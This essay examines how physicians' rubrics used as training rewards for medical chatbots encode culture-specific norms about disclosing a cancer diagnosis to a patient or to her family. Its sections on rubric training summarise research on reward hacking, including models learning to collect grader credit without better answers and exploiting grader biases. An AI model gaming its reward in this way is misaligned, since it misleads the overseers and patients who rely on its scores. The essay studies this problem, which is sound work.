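# Whose Professional Norms Are Encoded When Medical Experts' Rubrics Become AI Rewards

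## Professional norms, rubrics and rewards

Medical language models answer health questions in ordinary prose. Developers increasingly train them with rubrics, which are weighted checklists of what a good answer must contain. A second program scores each answer against the checklist, and training pushes the model toward answers that earn more points. Doctors write many of these checklists. Most of what they include is ordinary medicine, but some of it reflects professional norms, which are a profession's shared expectations about how its members ought to act. Some of these norms differ between countries, so a checklist that rewards a norm from one medical culture may teach it to a model that people consult in another.

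### A son's request

Suppose a son writes to a medical chatbot about his mother, who is 74, of sound mind, and has advanced pancreatic cancer, which usually kills within about a year. The hospital has told him but not her. He wants to keep the diagnosis from her, and asks what to say when she brings up her scan and how to get her doctors to go along. He does not mention whether she would want to know or which country they live in.

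Some families ask doctors to withhold information from patients. According to Sixth Tone's *The Backstory of China's Real-Life 'Farewells'*, relatives in China commonly hide cancer diagnoses from patients, often with the help of the patients' doctors. *Going the Distance*, a paper on patients who travel abroad for cancer care, describes a Saudi father who privately asks his 22-year-old daughter's American doctors not to tell her the details. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, a qualitative study, withholding information at a family's request was the source of moral conflict that physicians reported most often.

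A doctor trained in the United States would probably refuse the son's request. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls it "ethically unacceptable" to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies. But a doctor may spread the news over several conversations. Someone can also ask the mother how much she wants to know, and the doctor should honor her request to hear less or to have a person she chooses hear it for her. British guidance is similar. Under *Decision making and consent*, from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, a request from someone close to the patient is no reason to withhold what she needs for a decision. There is an exception for "serious harm", but the prospect that she might become upset or refuse treatment does not meet it.

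Japanese doctors have worked under different law. Masaki, Ishimoto and Asai (2014) reviewed the main court decisions in *Contemporary issues concerning informed consent in Japan*. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a doctor who had told a woman with gall bladder cancer that she had a gallstone. It found no duty to disclose the cancer if, in the doctor's judgment, the truth could affect her badly. In 2002 the court added that a doctor who does not tell the patient must contact the family, tell them, and discuss with them whether the patient should know. As of 2014, then, Japanese law did not require the doctor to tell the mother about her cancer or to hide it from her, but a doctor who did not tell her had to discuss it with the family.

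The National People's Congress' *Medical Practitioners Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires doctors to inform patients of their condition. But where this is "impossible or inappropriate", doctors inform close relatives and obtain their consent instead. This exception directly follows a clause on consent to operations and special treatments, and the article doesn't define "inappropriate". A doctor who expects the news to devastate an elderly patient therefore has some room to tell the family instead, at least when a treatment decision is pending. Practice has leaned toward the family. *To Tell or Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that doctors in Shandong often concealed cancer diagnoses. India's wording was looser still. In its *Code of Medical Ethics Regulations, 2002* (2002), the Medical Council of India asked doctors to ensure that "the patient, his relatives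 or his responsible friends" knew enough to serve the interests of patient and family. Because of the "or", telling only a relative could arguably satisfy the clause.

None of these doctors has misread the scan or misjudged the chemotherapy. They differ over what they owe to whom.

Three practices are in dispute. Truth-telling means informing a patient of a serious diagnosis or prognosis. Non-disclosure means withholding it, often because relatives ask. Family-first disclosure means telling relatives before the patient and letting them influence what the patient is told, though the patient may still be informed. The 41 Chinese relatives interviewed for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* described families that decided together, negotiated with clinicians, broke the news themselves and then adjusted what they told the patient as treatment went on.

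Paternalism is acting on a judgment of the patient's good in place of the patient's own choice. Its classic medical form is what the AMA (2011) called "therapeutic privilege", which means withholding information in the belief that disclosure is medically contraindicated. But disclosure can be paternalistic too, as when the mother has asked not to hear her prognosis and the doctor tells her anyway for her own good. The *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* (1981), issued by the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' associations, gives patients a right to full information and also a right to decline it and to choose who hears it instead. It allows withholding only exceptionally, where the information would seriously endanger life or health, and it asks doctors to inform people in a way that suits their culture. The son could quote parts of the declaration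 in his favor, but it gives his mother the right to choose who is told.

Some clinicians look for a compromise between the two positions. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, which gives advice on patients with an aggressive brain tumor, recommends that doctors tell relatives they respect the family's values, explain that the team will not lie, and then ask the patient whether she would rather hear the news herself or leave it to the family. This sensible approach would resolve many cases, but not quite this one, because the mother may guess the news from the question, which is what her son wants to prevent.

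### Four principles and no ranking

Doctors and ethicists often argue about such cases in terms of principlism, an approach that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed. It has four principles, which *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) defines as respect for the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in her best interest (beneficence), avoiding foreseeable harm (nonmaleficence), and balancing individual and public goods equitably (justice). Each principle is binding unless another outweighs it, and the framework deliberately does not rank them in advance.

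In the mother's case, autonomy favors asking her. Nonmaleficence gives reasons both for and against telling her, since the news may bring despair and discovering a lie may bring something worse. Beneficence depends on whether one thinks a good last year is an untroubled one or one she can arrange knowing it is her last. Justice is less relevant, although one could ask whether a 74-year-old woman is getting less say than her son would in her place.

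Two doctors can accept all four principles and still advise the son differently. Masaki and colleagues read the 1995 Japanese judgment as placing nonmaleficence above autonomy. Outside emergencies, the AMA's rule comes close to the reverse order. Principlism describes this disagreement well but has no built-in way to resolve it.

Physicians also disagree within a single country, so "the American norm" is a simplification. Chandak and colleagues gave 25 physicians in the United States 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favored different principles. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option. Most of the panel came from academic medical centers, so a wider sample might have split differently.

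### Models, rubrics and graders

A language model takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It builds an answer by choosing one word or fragment after another. Its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a question, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Training on thousands of questions can also change how the model answers questions outside the training set.

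In mathematics and programming, a computer can often determine the reward by checking the answer. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for medical questions, starts from the premise that much of medicine has no comparably easy check, since an answer may be partly correct, leave something out, or contain an error that hurts someone. Rubrics fill this gap. A rubric is a list of criteria, each a checkable statement that carries points, positive for desired content and negative for faults. For the son's message, one criterion might read: "Encourages the son to find out how much his mother wants to know." Another doctor might have written: "Helps the son plan with the medical team how the family will handle the news." The grader, itself a language model, reads the chatbot's answer and decides which criteria the answer meets. A short calculation turns those decisions into a single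 number, the rubric reward.

The grader's job does not include judging whether a criterion is a good one. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) give an example from HealthBench, a large test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released with rubrics by physicians. They translated its conversations into Japanese and kept the English criteria. A model advised a newly diagnosed diabetic to eat fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans), which is reasonable advice in Japan. The grader failed the answer on a criterion about protein, partly because it did not name foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

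Doctors' time is expensive, so they do not write every rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers had language models generate lists of 7 to 20 items from reference answers and label each item from "Essential" to "Pitfall". They then used the lists directly as rewards. A norm can enter such a rubric through the reference answer or the model that drafts the items, without any physician deliberately including it.

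### Factual, institutional and normative criteria

Rubric criteria differ in what would show them to be wrong. A factual criterion concerns diseases, bodies and drugs, for example the correct dose of a medicine. An institutional criterion concerns how a particular health system is arranged, for example which number to call for an ambulance. A normative criterion concerns how people ought to act, for example who should hear a diagnosis, in what order, and who should decide.

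Factual and institutional mismatches between countries can be large, but people can find and repair them without settling ethical questions. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan with the help of Japanese physicians. In a rubric about a cough syrup, changing only the product name to a Japanese one would have penalized a true statement about that product's ingredients, which can be checked against the package insert. Another conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, was about acute chest pain. A model told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. The answer scored 0.51 under the rubric that was only translated, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized leaving out aspirin, and 0.84 under the adapted one. Of 54 answers from 18 models, three from each, none met the Brazilian version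 of the emergency-call criterion and 48 met the Japanese version.

Hisada and colleagues list elements to adapt, including emergency contacts, insurance, drugs, guidelines, laboratory units and turns of phrase. The list does not include who should hear a diagnosis first. The omission is understandable, since a question like the son's may not have come up in 79 conversations, but reference sources such as package inserts and telephone directories would not have answered it.

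Clinical evidence would help answer the question but would not settle it alone. Much of the case for non-disclosure rests on the prediction that the truth will take away the patient's hope, which research can test. *Disclosing the Truth* (Sarafis, Tsounis and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 51 articles and found no clear answer on whether a bad diagnosis or unanswered doubt causes more stress, along with signs that secrecy can increase anxiety. If a large trial showed that patients who do not know are calmer, an American doctor could accept the result and still hold that the mother is entitled to the facts about her own body. The son might drop his argument about despair if the trial found the opposite, but still believe that bearing the news is a family's duty. Even choosing what to measure, such as calm or time to settle her affairs, depends on a judgment about what matters in the last year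 of life. A survey of what most patients want would also not establish this patient's wishes.

Institutional and normative mismatches can overlap. One HealthBench criterion concerned short-term use of clobetasol, a potent steroid, without a doctor's supervision. The mismatch with Japan is partly institutional, because the drug requires a prescription there. It is also partly normative, because the user in that conversation could not afford to go back to the clinic, and doctors have to judge how far to help such a person manage alone. Law also turns some norms into institutional facts, as the Chinese statute does, but rarely completely. Someone who knew every Japanese ruling up to 2014 would still have had to decide whether to tell the mother.

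### Measuring a norm and spreading it

The same criterion has different effects depending on how its score is used. When evaluators use a rubric to measure a model, they record the score and the model does not change. If the criterion carries a norm that does not fit the patient's setting, the results are misleading. A chatbot that helped the son plan a family-first disclosure would lose points under an American rubric, and a hospital in Japan reading the results could mistake a difference of norms for worse medicine. That mistake may lead the hospital to buy the wrong product, but someone can correct the rubric and score the old answers again.

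When developers train on the rubric, they use the score to adjust the model's parameters. Answers that miss the criterion become less probable, possibly for every user, including users in places where the doctors who wrote the criterion have never practiced. The effect may also extend to conversations for which nobody wrote a criterion. How far a norm spreads depends on how many training questions involve it, how many points it carries, and what the model had already learned from other text. The son's chatbot might also learn to ask where the family lives if the rubric rewards asking.

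This differs from reward hacking, the better-known failure of rubric training, in which a model learns to collect points without giving better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards with medical experiments, is named for that problem. A model that learns a foreign norm may do exactly what the criterion's author intended, and do it well, but for a patient the author did not have in mind, so a better grader would not catch the problem.

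A preference trained into a model can also affect more patients than one doctor's opinion. Chandak and colleagues put each of their 50 dilemmas to 12 language models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and the models were almost as consistent on dilemmas that divided the physicians. The study did not examine rubric training, so it cannot show where those fixed preferences came from, but such consistency would extend the reach of a trained-in preference. A son who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another doctor, but if he asks the same chatbot again he will most likely get the same answer, as will other families who ask it the same question.

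## How a physician's checklist becomes a training reward

In rubric training, the model writes several answers to each question, the grader checks them against the rubric, and the training program adjusts the model toward the answers that score higher. Major developers now use versions of this method. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though often in little detail.

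### From verdicts to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* sets out the usual arithmetic. Suppose a rubric has k criteria, each with a weight w. For each criterion the grader returns c = 1 if the answer meets it and c = 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. The researchers call this explicit aggregation. They weighted "Essential" criteria at 1.0, "Important" ones at 0.7, "Optional" ones at 0.3 and "Pitfall" ones at 0.9. They worded each pitfall as a fault to avoid, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding it.

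HealthBench instead gives faults negative points. It adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides by the maximum positive points, so a bad answer can score below zero. If the weights are the same size, the two conventions differ only by a shift and a change of scale, which the next step of training cancels out.

In the implicit variant, the grader reads the whole rubric alongside the answer and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The criteria still have labels such as "Essential", but the grader decides how much each one counts.

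### From a score to an update

A score of 0.6 could be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The most common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore compares answers to the same question. *Rubrics as Rewards* drew 16 answers per question and *ConRub-Med* drew eight. Each answer then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

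The standard deviation measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. An answer with a positive advantage did better than its group's average, and the program raises the probability of its words. It lowers the probability of the words in answers with negative advantages. A larger advantage produces a larger change, up to a limit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets that limit at a 28% rise or a 20% fall in a word's probability, beyond which further change in the same update does not improve the training objective.

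Every word in an answer receives the same advantage, because the program doesn't record which sentence earned the points. If an answer scores well for its advice on talking to the mother, training also reinforces its tone, its length and everything else in it.

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A rubric can therefore only select among answers that the model already gives. If all 16 answers to the son refuse to help him hide the diagnosis, a criterion against hiding it has no effect, and neither does a criterion in favor of telling relatives first. This could happen often, since the models that Chandak and colleagues tested usually repeated one recommendation. Such repetition would slow the teaching of a new norm and make an old one hard to remove.

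### The son's request under two rubrics

An invented example shows how the same arithmetic can teach opposite norms. Suppose the model writes three answers to the son.

- Answer 1 tells him that his mother is entitled to know her diagnosis and that the relatives have no say in the matter.
- Answer 2 tells him that she is entitled to know, and advises asking her how much she wants to hear and going at her pace.
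- Answer 3 works through the relatives, plans a gradual disclosure, and drafts a message that conceals the diagnosis for now.

Two physicians each wrote a rubric. Rubric A gives 6 points for saying that the mother is entitled to know and 4 for advising the son to ask her what she wants to know, and deducts 8 for helping to conceal the diagnosis. Rubric B gives 6 points for having the relatives hear the news first and 4 for gradual disclosure, and deducts 8 for denying the relatives any say. Both rubrics have a maximum of 10 points and follow HealthBench's scoring convention.

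| | Score, Rubric A | Advantage, Rubric A | Score, Rubric B | Advantage, Rubric B | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.6 | 0.43 | −0.8 | −1.34 | −0.1 |
| Answer 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| Answer 3 | −0.8 | −1.38 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.1 |

Under Rubric A, the mean score is 0.27 and the standard deviation 0.77, so Answer 2 has an advantage of (1.0 − 0.27) / 0.77, or 0.95. Training makes Answer 2 more likely, Answer 1 somewhat more likely and Answer 3 much less likely. Under Rubric B, Answer 3 gains the most and Answer 1 loses the most.

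Rubric B also has a gap, because no criterion mentions the concealing message. Its author may think that relatives should hear first and still dislike putting a lie in writing. But the message shares the advantage of the answer that contains it, so training would reinforce it along with the rest.

Pooling the rubrics by averaging their scores gives −0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, so the model learns Answer 2. Many doctors in both traditions could accept that answer, but the model learns to give it to every family, including those in which the mother would want her son to hear first. Averaging does not give the model a way to learn when to answer differently, though criteria that vary with the patient's context might.

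The outcome of pooling also depends on which answers the model wrote. Without Answer 2 in the group, the remaining scores would be −0.1 and 0.1. Dividing them by their small standard deviation would turn them into advantages of −1 and +1. The difference of only 0.2 would then train the model toward the family-first answer, with its concealing message, as strongly as a larger difference would.

### Rubrics that models write

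Physicians wrote both rubrics in the example. *Rubrics as Rewards* tested how much changes when language models draft the rubrics instead. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' rubrics to score the responses.

| What produced the reward | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
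|---|---|
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics drafted by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics drafted by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| No rubric, a 1–10 rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| No rubric, a 1–10 rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |

The model-drafted rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics when the drafting model could see a good reference answer. The gap was 1.1 points, and the researchers give no margin of error for it. Without reference answers, the drafted rubrics did worse, scoring only 0.3 points higher than a simple rating against a reference. Much of the expertise therefore seems to come from the reference answer, which can also convey norms.

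Similar overall scores do not show that the drafting model shares the physicians' norms. Questions of ethics are rare in this kind of data, making up 377 of the 20,166 prompts (1.9%) in the paper's medical training set. Two rubric writers could therefore disagree on most of these questions and still produce models with nearly the same overall score.

A drafting model can add its own norms because its instructions leave much unspecified. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* suggest covering "patient-centeredness", empathy and harmlessness, among other qualities, but don't define them. A doctor who tells the mother directly and a doctor who shields her at her son's request could each claim to be patient-centered. The drafting model will probably use the interpretation most common in its training.

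That reading may also change with the wording of the question. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models put autonomy first when the question presented the patient as the decision-maker, the patient's welfare first when clinicians were deciding, and justice first when a committee was. The study tested decisions rather than rubric drafting, but a model that shifts in this way might draft different criteria for the son's message than for the same question from his mother's doctor.

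Drafted rubrics also tend to miss what people leave unsaid. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs from general chat, coding, science and other areas. Models were 27% less accurate with rubrics they wrote themselves than with rubrics written by human experts. They handled explicit instructions well but overlooked implicit requirements, such as avoiding jargon when explaining blockchain to someone's grandparents. The son's message also has an implicit requirement, since he doesn't say what his mother would want. The two physicians disagree about whether a good answer must raise his mother's wishes.

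*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics models drafted without examples shared little wording with HealthBench's, and that drafts improved when the models could see rubrics for similar questions. But a model that learns from those examples which clinical details matter can also learn the norms of the physicians who wrote them.

Developers filter the drafts to remove bad criteria, but the filters can also remove norms. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one, then drops any criterion that the weaker model's answers meet at a rate more than 10 percentage points higher. This is a reasonable test for factual criteria, since the stronger model probably knows more medicine. But suppose the relatives receive the news first in one of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones. The rates are 20% and 33%,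 so the filter would delete Rubric B's main criterion. The deletion would reflect the stronger model's habits, which are weak evidence about whether families should hear first.

*ConRub-Med* selects rubric criteria by agreement between models. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each draft 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and only those supported by all three can be kept. A model trained on the filtered criteria scored 32.7 on a hard subset of HealthBench, against 23.6 to 26.0 for models trained on rubrics from just one of the three. But the filter also removes norms that only one drafter includes while keeping those that all three share. All three come from American companies and probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement on a disputed practice is weak evidence that doctors agree.

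*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the most direct example of a model settling a disagreement. The paper used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to merge long checklists into a few broad criteria. Where two items on a checklist conflict, the model is told to state "what the CORRECT position is, not just note that people disagree". The instructions also refer it to an expert-reviewed rubric, but in the training data that rubric was the same checklist in another format. If someone had combined Rubrics A and B into one checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had to choose between them with no outside help. The instruction makes sense for conflicting drug doses, but for the son's request it treats a dispute between professionals as if it had one correct answer. Shan and Shao warn more generally that people may come to treat cultural and institutional biases in a rubric as objective standards.

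### What the grader credits

Even a carefully written criterion affects training only through the grader's verdicts, and graders make mistakes. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader gave it the point. A model trained on verdicts like this would learn to mention regional differences without finding out where the patient lives, even though the criterion was meant to make it adapt to local practice.

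To see how common such errors are, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. They deleted the content the criterion required, kept the generic statements, and graded the answers again. GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

One grading error can change what the model learns from a group of answers. Suppose the grader wrongly credits Answer 1, which tells the son that the relatives have no say, with advising him to ask the mother what she wants to know. Answers 1 and 2 would then both score 1.0 under Rubric A, with an advantage of 0.71 each. Training would still discourage concealment, but it would no longer favor asking the mother over just asserting her rights.

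Grading errors also become more common as training goes on, because the model learns to produce answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They had three stronger models check the criteria on which the trained model had newly begun to earn credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrong credits across all their medical and science runs, the grader filled in something the answer had left unsaid. Criteria about breaking bad news may be especially prone to this error, since they often depend on whether the speaker says something outright or only hints at it.

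Other errors come from the grader's preferences, which can reflect a norm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as learning to cater to the training grader's preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave graders known biases and could reliably get models to learn to exploit them. Biases also occur without being planted. On HealthBench criteria, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the small model Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, although the Llama models showed no strong self-preference. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) reports that graders diverged systematically from human experts on cultural criteria that left part of the requirement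 implicit. A grader biased toward frank disclosure might therefore read a vague criterion such as "handles the family sensitively" in favor of Answer 2, whatever the criterion's author meant.

### Weights as a ranking of principles

The four principles of medical ethics are not ranked, but explicit aggregation requires assigning points to each criterion, and this effectively ranks the principles. Rubric A deducts more points for helping to conceal the diagnosis than it awards for affirming the mother's right to know. Someone has to choose these point values, and small changes to them can reverse what the model learns.

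A fourth answer tells the son that his mother is entitled to know and advises asking her what she wants to know, but drafts the concealing message because he asked for one. Under Rubric A it earns 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 points and scores 0.2, well below Answer 1's 0.6.

The drafting instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* would not allow those weights. They set essential criteria at 5 and important ones at 3 or 4, and they let pitfalls subtract only 1 or 2 points. With weights of 5, 4 and −2, Answer 4, which includes the concealing message, now leads with 7/9, or 0.78, to Answer 1's 5/9, or 0.56. For training with explicit aggregation, however, the researchers replaced the drafted numbers with a fixed value for each label. With 1.0 for the essential criterion, 0.7 for the important one and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, Answer 1 leads again, with 0.73 to Answer 4's 0.65. The criteria are the same each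 time. A researcher could easily choose between these schemes for convenience, without noticing that the choice determines whether an answer that helps with a lie can outscore one that doesn't by adding a few respectful sentences.

The paper's results suggest that weights hardly matter. A model trained without the category labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, slightly better than the 37.2% of one trained with them, and leaving out the pitfalls made no difference. But these scores are averages over all kinds of medical questions, most of which involve no conflict between principles, so they are weak evidence about questions like the son's.

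### How adding up points changes the answer

Answer 4 exploits a general weakness of adding up points, which is that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this effect by training Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics with explicit aggregation and scoring it in two ways. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual conversations. Appropriateness is its score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on and which apply across many conversations. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

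| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, where all in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |

After training, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. A test on the untrained model's answers showed why. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

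Neither weighting the critical criteria more heavily nor halving the permitted answer length helped. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and using a single overall rating recovered nearly 40%. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did the scoring, but it agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another. The evidence that aggregation matters is therefore good, at least for models of this size. Aggregation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because every version that usefully improved coverage stayed far below the untrained model on appropriateness.

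Mahmoud and colleagues also found that rubric training could make answers worse, even with a strong grader. Frontier models judging by the rubric chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions, but without a rubric they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The researchers attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than every way it can go wrong, and in the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer must contain. In HealthBench, the figure was 76.1%.

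This imbalance probably favors some norms over others. A criterion such as "states the prognosis" is easy to write and grade. It is harder to write one for restraint, such as not volunteering survival figures to a patient who hasn't asked for them. Doctors in any country who value restraint may find that a checklist captures less of what they do well, and that training on it produces a model that says too much.

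Even technical details of how the score is summed can decide which norm training reinforces. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises any negative reward to zero during training. Applying the same rule to Rubric B raises Answer 1 from −0.8 to 0 and the group's average from 0.2 to 0.47. Answer 2 still scores 0.4, but that is now below average, so its advantage drops from 0.27 to −0.16. Training would then discourage the answer that advises asking the mother, although neither the physician nor the grader changed anything.

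The remedies also encode norms. An overall rating leaves the grader to weigh the principles, and the physician who wrote the criteria can no longer see or correct that weighing. Grouping makes some criteria non-negotiable. If all three criteria in Rubric A form one group, Answer 4 scores zero because meeting other criteria can no longer offset its concealing message. Answer 1 also scores zero, because it never suggests asking the mother what she wants. Training would then discourage Answer 1's blunt defense of her right to know exactly as much as Answer 4's help in deceiving her. Some physicians would accept that and others would not, but in this study DeepSeek-V4-Pro grouped the criteria.

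## Who writes the criteria and what happens when they disagree

Researchers often use HealthBench to train or test medical models, so its criteria influence more than OpenAI's products. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025), an article on the benchmark, 262 physicians from 26 specialties worked on it, and they have practiced in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. The conversations fall under seven themes: emergency referrals, seeking context, global health, health data tasks, adapting to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and depth of response. Most of the conversations are synthetic, according to *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of medical tests for language models.

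Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation, and physicians gave each of these between −10 and +10 points. The exceptions are the 34 consensus criteria that physicians agreed on, which cover 3,671 of the conversations.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their rubric items without explaining why one matters more than another, and it generates rubrics from clinical guidelines instead. Guidelines are a good remedy where they summarize evidence, as they do for drug doses, but they would not help much with the son's request because someone would still have to choose which guideline to use. A rubric based on the AMA's code would resemble Rubric A, which rewards telling the mother, while one based on Japan's 2002 ruling would be closer to Rubric B, which rewards telling the relatives first.

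### Practice experience in 60 countries

The 60 countries are those where the physicians have practice experience. Warner and colleagues describe the physicians as "from 60 countries", which is a different claim. A doctor who trained in London and spent a year at a hospital in Nairobi has practice experience in Kenya but may never have adopted the norms of Kenyan doctors.

The number of countries also doesn't show how many physicians practiced in each. It would be the same if 203 of the 262 had worked only in the United States and each of the other 59 in a different country. Even an equal split would give only about four physicians per country. If a country's doctors were evenly divided on whether relatives may hear a diagnosis before the patient does, four doctors chosen at random would all agree one time in eight.

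These physicians were also not a random sample. They were willing to work on an American company's project, and they probably know more about English-language medical ethics than most of their colleagues at home. This matters little for a criterion about chest pain, but it could matter a lot for one about whether the family may decide what doctors tell a patient.

### What a consensus filter removes

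Requiring physicians to agree on criteria is a sensible way to remove mistakes and personal quirks, but it also removes criteria on which competent doctors differ, including norms that vary between cultures.

Suppose that 95% of physicians would endorse a criterion about a drug's dose, 60% would endorse one saying that the mother is entitled to know her diagnosis, and the other 40% would endorse one saying that her relatives should hear first. If a criterion is kept only when three randomly chosen physicians all endorse it, the dose criterion is kept 86% of the time (0.95³), the mother's entitlement 22% (0.6³), and the family-first criterion 6% (0.4³). Most of the time, the final list would contain neither criterion about who should be told.

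Under majority voting, the mother's entitlement passes 65% of the time with three voters and 75% of the time with eleven. In a very large panel, it almost always passes and the family-first criterion almost never does. Majority voting therefore tends to adopt the larger group's norm, while unanimity tends to leave a disputed norm out. The result of a majority vote depends heavily on who is on the panel, so the distribution of the 262 physicians matters.

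*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) provides a small example of this filtering. It used HealthBench's 482 conversations on emergency referrals, which physicians had sorted into emergencies, conditional emergencies and non-emergencies. The researchers left out the 29 conversations in which no category had a majority. This was reasonable, because a test of accuracy needs a correct answer, but it means that the test doesn't measure accuracy on the conversations that divided the physicians most.

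Physicians also seem to write few criteria on openly disputed questions. *Position* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later test based on clinicians' chats, with medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria and contradicted 28. Only nine criteria concerned questions on which a guideline acknowledged a lack of consensus or evidence. A language model did most of the matching, with manual checks. The researchers also set aside 150 criteria as not clinical, and a criterion about who should hear a diagnosis could have been among them.

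Leaving a norm out of a rubric does not make the trained model neutral. If no criterion covers who should hear first, the model will probably keep giving the son the advice it gave before, which comes from text and training that no panel of physicians reviewed.

The filter applies only to HealthBench's consensus criteria. A criterion written for one conversation can reflect a single physician's view of what families are owed. HealthBench could therefore leave a disputed norm out of its consensus criteria and still reward one side in a particular conversation.

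### What 60,896 judgments show

HealthBench's developers also asked physicians to check whether models' answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 of the physicians. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, usually judged by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

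This is better than chance, but not by much. The physicians gave credit 77% of the time, and two people who gave credit at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. Disagreement was highest for criteria about seeking context (30.0%) and lowest for those about hedging (19.2%).

The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in the verdicts came from each source. The total variance, a measure of how spread out the verdicts are, was 0.1807.

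| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which physician was judging | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Differences between physicians account for only a small share of the variance. A typical physician gave credit about 7 percentage points more or less often than average (standard deviation 0.066). The remaining 81.8% includes both physicians' reactions to particular answers and their inconsistency, which the analysis cannot separate because no physician judged the same case twice. Neither medical specialty nor HealthBench's own labels explained much of this remainder.

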